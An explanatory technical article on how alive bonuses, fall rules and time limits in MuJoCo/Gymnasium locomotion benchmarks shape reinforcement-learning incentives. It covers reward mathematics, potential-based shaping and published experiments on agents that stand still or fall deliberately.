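# Alive bonuses, early termination and time limits in simulated locomotion benchmarks

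## How locomotion benchmarks reward, end and cut off an episode

In simulated locomotion benchmarks, a program learns to move a jointed body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, forward through a physics simulation. Researchers use these tasks to compare methods for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The best-known set runs on the physics engine MuJoCo and comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used these tasks.

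All the tasks discussed here reward forward speed. Most also give an alive bonus, a constant reward for each time step on which the body has not fallen, and have a fall rule, which ends the episode as a failure when, for example, the torso's height leaves a set range. A time limit stops every episode after a fixed number of steps. Only the speed reward describes locomotion. The other rules determine whether walking earns more reward than balancing on the spot, and whether staying upright earns more than falling.

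### The learning problem

At each step, the learner, called the agent, observes the state of the simulation (for a walking body, largely joint angles and velocities), chooses an action (a torque for each powered joint) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In these tasks the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network to increase the total reward. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced Gymnasium's predecessor, divided the agent's experience into episodes. Each episode starts from a randomly drawn state and runs until the environment, meaning the simulated task, reaches an end.

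The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version of it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, used γ = 0.99 for their locomotion tasks, which is typical. At that setting, a reward's weight halves with every 69 steps of delay, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its undiscounted value. Duan and colleagues scored the algorithms on undiscounted returns, however, so the number in a results table can differ from the quantity the algorithm was optimizing.

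Many algorithms also learn a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the return still to come from state s. A common way to train it is to move V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. At the end of an episode, the formula still needs a value for the state after the last step, and the right value depends on why the episode ended.

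### The bodies and where they came from

The descriptions and settings of the five tasks below come from the Farama Foundation's library reference pages *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah*.

Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso and one leg, made up of a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. It has three powered joints and has to hop forward. Walker2d adds a second leg, giving it six powered joints, and has to walk. Ant is a three-dimensional robot with four legs and eight powered joints. Humanoid has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 powered joints, and has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs and six powered joints, and its only goal is speed.

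Some of these bodies began outside reinforcement learning. The Humanoid task goes back to *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, a 2012 paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov on planning movements by direct computation. Their software worked out a simulated humanoid's motions as it went along, about seven times slower than real time, and could get the humanoid up off the ground from an arbitrary pose. The Gymnasium task instead ends the episode when the humanoid falls, so this rule reflects a choice by the task's designers and not a limit of the simulated body. Hopper also descends from work by the same three researchers.

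Two papers from 2015 combine an alive bonus with a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) ended Hopper's episodes when the torso's height or angle crossed a threshold, and gave a bonus of 1 for each step before that. According to the caption to their learning curves, a hopper or walker can reach a certain score without any forward velocity, just by learning to stand. One of the methods they compared, the older natural gradient, did fail to produce a hopping or walking gait that made forward progress.

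In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set up a three-dimensional biped and the quadruped that became Ant. The biped earned a constant bonus of 0.2 per step and the quadruped 0.05. An episode ended when the centre of mass dropped below 0.8 m for the biped or 0.2 m for the quadruped. The reward also included penalties for joint torque and impacts, which the agent could stop by falling and ending the episode. Without the bonus, they wrote, the agent might learn to end its episodes as quickly as possible. They offered this original rationale for the bonus as a precaution, not an experimental finding.

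Duan and colleagues then put versions of all five bodies into a suite of 31 control tasks. They warned that penalties on effort and falling can cause an agent early in training to get stuck either staying at the origin or diving forward slowly. OpenAI Gym followed in 2016 with its own MuJoCo tasks, a few adapted from that suite, and Gymnasium inherited the Gym tasks.

The alive bonuses and time limits have changed considerably between benchmarks, which suggests that they don't reflect anything about walking itself. Duan and colleagues kept the bonuses of 0.2 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the ant, while Gymnasium now uses 5 and 1. The time limit was 2,000 steps in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and 500 in the suite by Duan and colleagues, and it is 1,000 in Gymnasium.

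### The current defaults

Version 5 of the tasks arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list no later MuJoCo version up to the release of April 2026. The defaults are these:

| Task | Alive bonus per step | Forward-reward weight | Control-cost weight | Fall rule: the episode ends when | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | torso height is not above 0.7 m, or torso angle leaves ±0.2 rad | 1,000 steps (8 s) |
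| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso angle leaves ±1 rad | 1,000 steps (8 s) |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 1,000 steps (15 s) |
| HalfCheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | never | 1,000 steps (50 s) |

The seconds are simulated time, which differs between tasks because their steps differ in length. Ant and Humanoid also have a small penalty for contact forces. Hopper and Ant episodes also end when state values become extreme or non-finite, apparently to guard against a simulation that has broken down.

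The forward reward is the weight times the speed in metres per second, so the table shows how fast a body must move for its forward reward to equal its alive bonus. That speed is 1 m/s for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 4 m/s, a running pace, for Humanoid.

The control cost is the weight times the sum of the squared actions. With every joint at full torque, it is only 0.003 per step in Hopper and 0.272 in Humanoid, where the bonus is 5. In Ant, full torque on all eight joints gives a control cost of 4 per step against a bonus of 1, and even torques chosen uniformly at random give about 1.33 on average. An untrained Ant that thrashes without moving forward therefore loses reward on a typical step, and a fall would stop the losses.

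HalfCheetah has no alive bonus and no early termination. It serves later as a control case, because any effect that the bonus or the fall rule causes in the other four tasks should be absent in HalfCheetah. The comparison is imperfect because HalfCheetah also has a different body. A cleaner test keeps the same body and changes only the rules. Gymnasium allows this by letting users adjust the bonus, the cost weights and the height range, and turn off the fall rule with a single setting.

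### One step of Humanoid

The Humanoid reward for a step on which the body is still up is

reward = 5 + 1.25 × speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) − contact cost

Suppose the humanoid's centre of mass moves forward by 1.5 cm during a step. A step lasts 0.015 seconds, so the speed is 1 m/s and the forward reward is 1.25. Suppose also that each of the 17 joints applies a torque of 0.2, half the permitted maximum. The squares add up to 17 × 0.04 = 0.68, and the control cost is 0.068. If the squared contact forces sum to 40,000, the weight of 0.0000005 turns them into a cost of 0.02. (The reference page is ambiguous about a cap on this term. On one reading the cost would be smaller still, and the total would hardly change.) The reward for the step is

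5 + 1.25 − 0.068 − 0.02 = 6.162

The alive bonus makes up about 81% of the reward per step for a humanoid walking at 1 m/s. A humanoid that stands still with the same torques and contact forces earns 4.912 per step, so walking adds about a quarter. Over a full 1,000 steps, the walker collects 6,162 and the stander 4,912. If the walker falls before about step 800, it ends with less than a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps.

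If the torso instead sinks to 0.98 m on that same step, its height is outside the permitted range. The episode ends, and the environment withholds the bonus, so the reward drops to 1.162. Versions before 5 gave the bonus even on the step of the fall.

### Termination and truncation

When the humanoid falls, the episode ends by termination, which means that the task itself has ended and the agent can earn no more reward. If the humanoid is still upright at step 1,000, the episode ends by truncation, which means that the time limit stopped it although the task could have continued. The original Gym interface reported both endings with a single flag, "done". Gymnasium has a separate signal for each, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* why learning algorithms need the distinction.

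In theory, a terminated episode enters an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero, so the value after a termination is zero. The value after a truncation need not be zero, because the agent would have kept collecting reward if the episode had continued. The algorithm should therefore bootstrap from its value estimate for the final state.

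The Humanoid step shows how much termination can change the training target. Suppose the value estimate for the next state is 400 and γ = 0.99. On an ordinary step, the target is 6.162 + 0.99 × 400 = 402.162. The target is the same if this is the thousandth step and the algorithm handles truncation correctly. If the torso has dropped to 0.98 m, the episode terminates and the target is 1.162. Of the 401 difference, 5 comes from the missing alive bonus and 396 from replacing the discounted value of the next state with zero. The designers did not choose the 396, which depends on the return the agent could otherwise have expected. If that return is negative, replacing it with zero is a gain.

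Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car that would crash just beyond it loses nothing, because the episode ends first. If the finish line truncates the episode instead, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the laps that count.

These rules can lead to three kinds of behaviour in the locomotion tasks. Standing still means keeping balance and collecting the alive bonus without moving forward. Deliberate falling means triggering the fall rule because continuing would bring less total reward than ending the episode. A last-moment lunge means throwing the body forward for a little extra speed just before the episode ends, when the resulting fall can no longer reduce the reward.

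## What the mathematics says about ending an episode

Whether a fall costs the agent anything depends on what the rest of the episode would have been worth. Under the absorbing-state convention, which Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, also describe, the return of an agent that falls on step T is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^T r_T + 0 + 0 + …

The zeros are not a punishment. Falling is bad only if the rewards they replace would have added up to more than zero.

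In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. Once the agent can end the episode, the zero point of the reward scale matters, because the agent gets zero for stopping. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, includes a very simple example. The agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Two versions of the task differ only in their reward, which is +1 per step in the first and −1 per step in the second. The agent should therefore continue for as long as it can in the first version and stop at once in the second.

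### The fall penalty inside an alive bonus

Suppose a task pays a bonus c on each of the T steps before the fall (steps 0 to T − 1) and no bonus on the step of the fall itself, as Gymnasium's current Humanoid does. The discounted bonuses form a geometric series:

c + cγ + … + cγ^(T−1) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

c/(1 − γ) − γ^T × c/(1 − γ)

The term c/(1 − γ) is the total discounted bonus an agent would receive if it never fell. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The other term is a penalty of the same size, applied at step T and discounted accordingly. A designer could therefore replace the alive bonus with a penalty of c/(1 − γ) for each fall without changing the ranking of policies.

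With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so Humanoid's bonus of 5 is equivalent to a hidden penalty of 500 for falling. A humanoid that falls on step 100 collects bonuses with a discounted value of 317, which is 500 minus the discounted penalty of 500 × 0.99^100 = 183. The bonus of 1 in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant corresponds to a penalty of 100. Duan and colleagues' humanoid had a bonus of 0.2 and the same discount factor, so its hidden penalty was 20.

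Before version 5, Humanoid also paid the bonus on the step of the fall, which made the hidden penalty 495. The Farama Foundation's fix therefore changed the incentive by about 1%.

Without discounting, the endless sum of bonuses has no finite value, but the time limit makes it finite. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the bonus is 5 per step, a walker that falls after T steps collects 5T, or 5,000 − 5 × (1,000 − T). The fall therefore reduces the total by 5 for every step it cuts off, so an early fall loses thousands in reward and a fall on the last step loses almost nothing.

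The two forms are interchangeable in the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some versions give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, and others give nothing until the pole drops and then −1. If the pole stays up for T steps and γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 − 100γ^T and −γ^T. Both rise as T grows, and the first is 100 times the second, plus 100.

Both forms remain in use. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives a simulated rat an alive reward of 1 on each step without a termination. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), which concerns a legged robot, charges for falls directly. Its fall term has a weight of −4, and after the conversion from seconds to steps this comes to exactly −4 on the step of the fall. If γ were 0.99 in both tasks, the rat's bonus at full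 weight would equal a fall penalty of 100, and the robot's fall penalty would equal a bonus of 0.04 per step. (The comparison says little about which designer cared more about falls, since the other rewards have different scales.)

### When the constant changes nothing

If every episode has the same length, γ^T is the same for every policy, so the bonus adds the same amount to every return. Giving HalfCheetah a bonus of 5 per step would raise each undiscounted score by 5,000 without changing which policy is best. Whether episode lengths vary matters when an algorithm infers rewards from human preferences, because the data may not determine the constant added to each reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if lengths do vary, an arbitrary constant can decide whether ending the episode is desirable.

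The same reasoning applies within a task that does have a fall rule. The alive bonus adds the same constant to the returns of any two policies that never fall, so it can't reverse their order. No bonus, however large, can make standing still better than a faster gait that never falls. The bonus only affects comparisons between policies that fall at different times or with different probabilities.

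The alive bonus determines how heavily the risk of falling counts against a policy. When falls happen by chance, the expected penalty is c/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where c is the bonus per step, γ is the discount factor and T is the time of the fall. With a small bonus, a fast gait that sometimes fails can still be the best policy. As the bonus grows, the best policy moves towards the one with the lowest average γ^T, and in the limit speed matters only between policies with the same average. The rat paper describes its alive reward as discouraging early termination "without shaping behavior". That is right for gaits that are equally safe, but the alive reward can decide between a fast, unsteady gait and a slow, steady one.

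### How long a run must last to beat standing still

Standing still for 1,000 steps earns a humanoid a reward of about 5,000, ignoring the small penalties for torque and contact. Running at 2 m/s earns 5 + 1.25 × 2 = 7.5 per step. The runner must stay up for 5,000/7.5 ≈ 667 steps, or 10 seconds of simulated time, before its undiscounted return exceeds that of standing for the full 1,000 steps.

Discounting changes the answer a great deal. At γ = 0.99, standing for the whole episode is worth almost exactly 500, and running for T steps is worth

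7.5 × (1 − 0.99^T)/0.01 = 750 × (1 − 0.99^T)

This exceeds 500 once 0.99^T falls below one third, which happens at T = 110, so the runner now needs only 1.65 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for Hopper, whose bonus is 1.

| Task | Speed | Reward per step, before costs | Steps needed to match standing, undiscounted | Steps needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1 m/s | 6.25 | 800 | 161 |
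| Humanoid | 2 m/s | 7.5 | 667 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 4 m/s | 10 | 500 | 69 |
| Hopper | 1 m/s | 2 | 500 | 69 |
| Hopper | 2 m/s | 3 | 334 | 41 |

Because the last two columns differ, a policy that is better under an algorithm's objective can score worse in a results table. A humanoid that runs at 2 m/s and falls after 200 steps has a discounted return of about 650, compared with 500 for standing, but its undiscounted score is 1,500, compared with 5,000. If training changed the policy from standing to running, the algorithm's objective would improve while the score in the table fell.

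Real policies fall at unpredictable times, so a fixed chance of falling on each step may be a more natural model. At γ = 0.99 and 2 m/s, running then earns the same return as standing if the runner falls about once per 200 steps. Without discounting, over a 1,000-step episode, the break-even rate drops to about one fall per 1,140 steps.

These figures compare two fixed policies, but an agent can also switch between them. If a run is certain to end in a fall but the humanoid can brake, it earns the most by running until shortly before the fall and then standing. If it can run for the full 1,000 steps, it earns 7,500, which is more than it earns by standing under either measure. So standing still is the best available behaviour in Humanoid only if running is too dangerous.

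Ant is less clear-cut, because its control cost is much larger. Walking at 1 m/s adds 1 to the reward at each step, and the control cost cancels this gain when the squared torques sum to 2, as they do when every joint applies half its maximum torque. If an ant needs more torque than that to walk at 1 m/s and little to stand, standing earns more per step even when walking carries no risk of ending the episode.

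### When falling on purpose pays

An agent that gets no alive bonus might average −0.5 per step because its penalties outweigh its forward reward. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is −0.5/0.01 = −50 if it continues forever and about 0 if it falls at once, so falling gives the higher return.

Either remedy from above can reverse the choice. A bonus of more than 0.5 per step makes the average reward positive, and each further step then adds to the return. For a fall penalty P, the return from staying up for T steps and then falling is

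−50 × (1 − γ^T) − γ^T P = −50 + γ^T (50 − P)

If P is less than 50, the bracket is positive and the agent does best to make γ^T as large as possible by falling immediately. If P is more than 50, the bracket is negative and the agent should delay the fall for as long as it can. In this simple case the best choice switches abruptly at 50, so a penalty of 49 has no effect on it and a penalty of 51 reverses it.

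The required bonus is 0.5 at any discount factor γ, but the required fall penalty rises from 50 to 500 when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999. This is because a higher γ gives more weight to the later negative rewards that the agent would avoid by falling. Raising γ after tuning a fall penalty can therefore bring back deliberate falling, even if the reward is unchanged. An alive bonus avoids this problem, which is a practical argument for using one, though the bonus and the penalty are equivalent at any single value of γ.

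At γ = 0.99, the same threshold means that the collapse-retreat robot's fall penalty of 4 makes staying upright better than falling only if the agent loses less than 0.04 per step on average by doing so.

The untrained, thrashing Ant is in much the same position as the agent with −0.5. If it makes no headway, it loses about 0.33 per step, so thrashing forever has a discounted value of about −33, and falling is better. But if it can keep its torso above 0.2 m with almost no torque, it earns nearly 1 per step, for a discounted total of almost 100, which is far better than falling.

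### A bad optimum and a missed optimum

Deliberate falling and standing still can therefore each have two causes. The reward may give the unwanted behaviour the highest return, in which case a stronger learning algorithm will find it more reliably. Or the intended behaviour may have the highest return, but the learner never finds it. For example, an agent that learns by small adjustments can settle on standing still because every small change towards walking makes it fall sooner, even though walking competently would earn more.

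In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) plotted traps of the second sort for a task small enough to show in full. A controller had to keep a pendulum upright using one adjustable number, θ, which set how much torque it applied for a given tilt. The penalty at each step was the squared tilt plus the squared torque, so lower totals were better. Plotted against θ, the total penalty was lowest near −0.1, where the pendulum balances, and had another dip near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller applies no torque. They note that the equivalent for a simulated humanoid is resting on the ground.

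They then ended each episode once the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians. Termination can remove the hanging-down solution, since the pendulum can no longer hang there for a tolerable score. But because every step still had a cost, termination also created a new dip at θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum past the limit to stop the costs. A learner that starts on the wrong side of the hump between this dip and the balancing solution will end up in the dip, although balancing is still better. Adding an alive bonus removed the false solution, as did replacing the costs with rewards between 0 and 1. They also recommend a termination penalty to mitigate the problem.

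Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest non-negative rewards as a default because they remove the need to tune a bonus or a penalty. This works, on the absorbing-state account, because ending an episode can't increase the total reward if no reward is below zero. However, non-negative rewards don't discourage standing still, and in their pendulum tests, converting the rewards also slowed some of the optimization. They found the smoothing effect of termination in a simulated 3D humanoid as well, but that evidence is weaker because they could only plot two-dimensional slices through a space with more than two million dimensions, and such slices can miss local optima.

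Comparing returns can distinguish the two failures. If a hand-built or separately trained walker scores higher than the standing policy under the same reward and discount factor, the reward doesn't favour standing, and the problem may lie in exploration, initialization or training time. If the walker scores lower, more training won't help. Without such a walker, the behaviour alone doesn't show which failure occurred. This applies to the reports in *Learning to Locomote* (2020) that a large bonus led an algorithm to neglect the other rewards, and in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) that robots trained from scratch tend to halt before stepping stones and balance beams.

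### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

A designer who suspects a missed optimum may want to add rewards that guide the learner without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to each step from state s to state s′ the shaping reward

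F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) states that the guarantee holds if the task never ends or if every episode ends in an absorbing state with zero potential.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the condition comes from. Add up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, each with its discount. The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. What remains is

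shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so they can affect the potential of the final state, Φ(s_N), but not that of the starting state, Φ(s₀). Unless Φ(s_N) is zero, the shaping can change the best policy.

In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with potential zero can reach two endings. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, their returns become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 990 and 109.9. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original returns of 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the last step to zero instead, but shows that this fails because the same distortion can arise one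 step earlier.

Failing to set the final potential to zero could easily reward diving in a locomotion task. Suppose the potential is 10 for every metre travelled, without discounting. A hopper that throws itself 3 m forward and falls has collected 30 in shaping rewards. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts that 30 on the last step, but leaving it at 30 lets the hopper keep the reward for diving.

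Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a fixed number of steps, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) repeat this requirement for truncation in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The requirement is correct if the return the agent optimizes ends at the time limit. If the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, s_N, as it should when the task could have continued, that state must keep its ordinary potential. Its shaped value is its original value minus Φ(s_N), so the bootstrapped estimate cancels the potential in the last shaping reward. Setting the potential to zero there would leave an error of −γΦ(s_N) in the training target.

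An alive bonus of c is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), the shaping reward is exactly c on each ordinary step. Müller and Kudenko derive this equivalence and criticize an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts for leaving out the requirement that terminal states have zero potential. For Humanoid the constant potential is −500, so the potential would have to rise to zero at a fall, and the environment would have to give the agent a reward of 500 on that step. That reward would make up for every bonus the fall had cut off, and the alive bonus would no longer influence the best policy. The bonus discourages falling only because Gymnasium gives no such reward.

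The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly a learner finds it or whether it does so in the time available. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this with an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They used the ideal potential, the true value of each state. When the learner's value estimates started at zero, it found the route quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Shifting all the potentials by a constant can correct for poor initial estimates, but the shift cannot apply to terminal states, so it adds a reward or penalty to every ending. The learner may then try to end episodes anywhere, or avoid all endings, including good ones. A humanoid with a refund of 500 for falling would have the same best policy as one with neither bonus nor refund, but early in training, with value estimates near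 zero, it would receive 5 for a step upright and 500 for a fall.

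## Experiments that vary the alive bonus and the fall rule

A calculation can show which policy has the highest return, but finding out which policy a learning algorithm will reach takes experiments that change only the alive bonus or the fall rule. Such experiments are uncommon because most papers take a benchmark's rules as given. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) observed in *DeepMimic* that authors often mention fall rules only in passing and that nobody had evaluated their effect well.

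### Three alive bonuses on one walker

Reda, Tao and van de Panne tested the alive bonus directly in *Learning to Locomote* by training Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They used the PyBullet simulator, whose locomotion tasks resemble the MuJoCo ones but have their own reward terms. They trained with TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside networks that estimate the value of each action, and ran each setting with the same ten random seeds. Because a larger bonus raises the score of any policy that stays upright, they tested every trained policy with the bonus removed from the reward.

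PyBullet's default alive bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the agents fell forward and didn't learn a basic gait, while with a bonus of 5 they balanced and never took a step.

Agents trained with a bonus outscored those trained without one, even though the test used the reward without the bonus. The agents trained without a bonus had therefore missed a better policy under their own reward. (TD3 optimized a discounted return, with γ = 0.99, while the test score was presumably undiscounted, but a steady walker should beat a short dive on both.) So an alive bonus can help even when the task already favours walking. A plausible reason is that an untrained walker falls almost at once, and the quickest way to earn more reward before the fall is to lunge. With a bonus, it also earns more by staying up a little longer, which gives it more chances to discover how to step.

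The agents with a bonus of 5 are harder to judge because the test reward differed from their training reward, but another result in the same paper allows a rough check. Under the default settings, TD3 scored about 2,459 on Walker2D, presumably with the bonus of 1 included. If those walkers stayed up for T steps on average, the same behaviour would earn 2,459 + 4T with a bonus of 5. Standing for all 1,000 steps earns at most 5,000, so walking earns more if T is above about 635. To score 2,459 in fewer steps than that, the walkers would have needed nearly 2.9 per step from forward progress, about twice what they would have needed over a full episode. The standing agents therefore probably missed a better policy too, which is consistent with Reda and colleagues' description of both failures as local minima.

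Testing three alive bonuses on one body isn't enough to find the value at which the agent starts standing still instead of walking. A bonus of 5 also isn't necessarily too large for other tasks, since Gymnasium's Humanoid uses it by default.

### Standing still with joint-angle targets

Besides the usual policies, which set torques directly, Reda and colleagues tried policies that choose a target angle for each joint and leave the torque to a simple controller:

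torque = −k_p × (angle − target angle) − k_d × (joint speed)

The constant k_p sets how strongly the joint springs back towards its target, and k_d sets how strongly the controller damps the motion. A policy that sets torques has to keep correcting them to stay upright, whereas one that sets target angles can give the same output at every step and let the controller hold the pose. Standing still this way is easy to learn and earns the alive bonus. Agents with target angles were more prone to getting stuck standing still, and Walker2D had the most trouble.

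The remedy for Walker2D changed the starting pose and kept the reward the same. For the first 180,000 steps, episodes began with joint angles drawn from a range 30% as wide as each joint allows, instead of from a nearly fixed pose. Training moved to the usual start after the agent had learned a basic gait. For the other bodies, the remedy was to double the random noise in the actions. The walker started moving without a change to its reward, which suggests that poor search had held it back and that the reward itself didn't favour standing.

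Target angles often sped up early learning, although some agents ended with lower rewards than under torque control. Hämäläinen and colleagues also found target angles more efficient in their pendulum tests. They explained that a target-angle action describes part of a desired state, so an early mistake disturbs later steps less. Using target angles as actions also makes a fixed standing pose easy to find.

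*Light-Loco-Parkour* uses a different remedy for robots that halt in front of obstacles, adding a reward for forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. This directly changes how much reward the robot gets for moving compared with halting, whereas varied starting poses only change what it tries during training.

### Where the pendulum's false optimum comes from

When Hämäläinen and colleagues ended their pendulum's episodes at a tilt of 2 radians, a false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum past the limit. One can work out roughly why it lies there from their published constants.

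The pendulum's angular acceleration is τ + 0.0981 sin α. Here α is the tilt, τ = θα is the controller's torque, and 0.0981 reflects gravity and the pendulum's length. For small tilts the acceleration is about (θ + 0.0981)α. If θ is below −0.0981, the torque outweighs gravity and pushes the pendulum back towards upright, which fits the balancing solution near −0.1. If θ is higher, the tilt grows roughly exponentially at the rate √(θ + 0.0981).

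The penalty at each step is α² + τ², or (1 + θ²)α². Adding it up from a small tilt to the limit gives a total that is roughly proportional to

(1 + θ²)/√(θ + 0.0981)

More torque increases the penalty at each step but shortens the fall. The expression has its minimum at θ ≈ 0.52, very close to the dip in the plot. The total penalty at this torque is about half that of letting the pendulum tip over unaided. The penalty on effort therefore limits how much effort the controller puts into falling, but doesn't prevent deliberate falling.

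A large effort penalty also made the other false optimum, where the pendulum hangs down with no torque, almost as good as balancing. Longer episodes made the false optima more pronounced because a pendulum that strayed had more time to build up penalties.

These plots show the shape of the objective, and a better shape may not produce better learning. For the pendulum, an optimizer found the best sequence of torques at nearly the same speed with and without termination, so they left out the curves for that comparison.

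The humanoid test used a 16-joint body from Unity's machine-learning toolkit and ended the episode when any part other than the feet touched the ground. The smoothing effect of termination appeared in the plots for both fixed sequences of actions and neural-network policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But the humanoid learning curves compare optimization methods, not runs with and without the fall rule, so the benefit to learning is an inference from the plots.

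### Changing the incentives and filtering the data

A fall rule affects learning in two ways. It replaces all later rewards with zero, which changes which policies get high returns. It also stops the simulation, so the learner trains on different data.

Peng and colleagues described both effects. Without a fall rule, they argued, early training data consists mostly of a character struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity to model those states. Their episodes could last 20 seconds at 30 actions per second, or 600 steps. If a character fell after one second, 570 of those steps (95%) would come after the fall. They compared this to training an image classifier on a dataset in which one class far outnumbers the others.

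Their characters learned by imitating short clips of recorded or animated movement. At each step, the reward compared the character's joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions and centre of mass with the clip. None of these terms could go below zero, so ending an episode early could never increase the total reward, even without an alive bonus. The episode ended if certain parts of the body, such as the torso or head, touched the ground.

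They then trained a humanoid on four skills with and without the fall rule. In a separate comparison, they started each training episode in a fixed pose instead of at a random moment of the clip. They tested every policy without the fall rule and from a fixed starting pose, so differences in test conditions can't explain the gaps in scores. The scores are average returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Fall rule and varied starts | Varied starts, no fall rule | Fall rule, fixed start |
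|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Removing the fall rule cut scores on acrobatic motions by more than half but barely changed the score for walking. Peng and colleagues describe a local optimum in which the character falls and imitates the motion from the ground. Joint angles accounted for 65% of the imitation reward, so a character lying on its back could still earn part of it.

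Most of the scores come from one training run each, although the paper reports consistent behaviour across several runs. That is enough to take drops of at least 0.4 seriously, but not the 0.01 difference between two of the spinkick scores. A policy can also score well without performing the move. The backflip policy trained from a fixed start got 0.73 without ever flipping, by making a small backward hop and staying upright.

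The comparison doesn't show which of the two effects mattered, because the fall rule removes both. It stops the agent from earning reward by miming on the ground, and it keeps states the agent can't recover from out of the training data, where they would waste the network's capacity.

Two modified rules could separate the incentive to avoid falling from the filtering of post-fall steps out of the training data. To remove only the filter, an experimenter could let the simulation run on after a fall, give zero reward for the rest of the episode and still train on those steps. The agent would need to observe that it had already failed, or the same posture could have two different values. To remove only the incentive, the experimenter could stop at the fall but bootstrap from the final state, which trains the agent as if the episode had gone on. Peng and colleagues did not include either version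 in their comparison.

### Learning to walk without an alive bonus

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes teaching agents to respect a safety constraint, such as keeping out of lava in a maze, by ending the episode whenever they violate it. Falling over was one of the test cases.

One study trained agents on the MuJoCo Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks, with and without the fall rule. It removed the alive bonus from the training reward in both conditions and restored it for testing. If the bonus had stayed in, an agent without the fall rule would have collected 1,000 points from it in Hopper or Walker, or 5,000 in Humanoid, whatever it did, and the scores could not have been compared fairly. Some agents used TD3, and others used a version of TD3 with an added recurrent network that summarizes the most recent steps.

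Both versions learned to move forward in all three tasks when the fall rule was on, but in none of them when it was off. The added network sped up learning but didn't remove the need for the fall rule.

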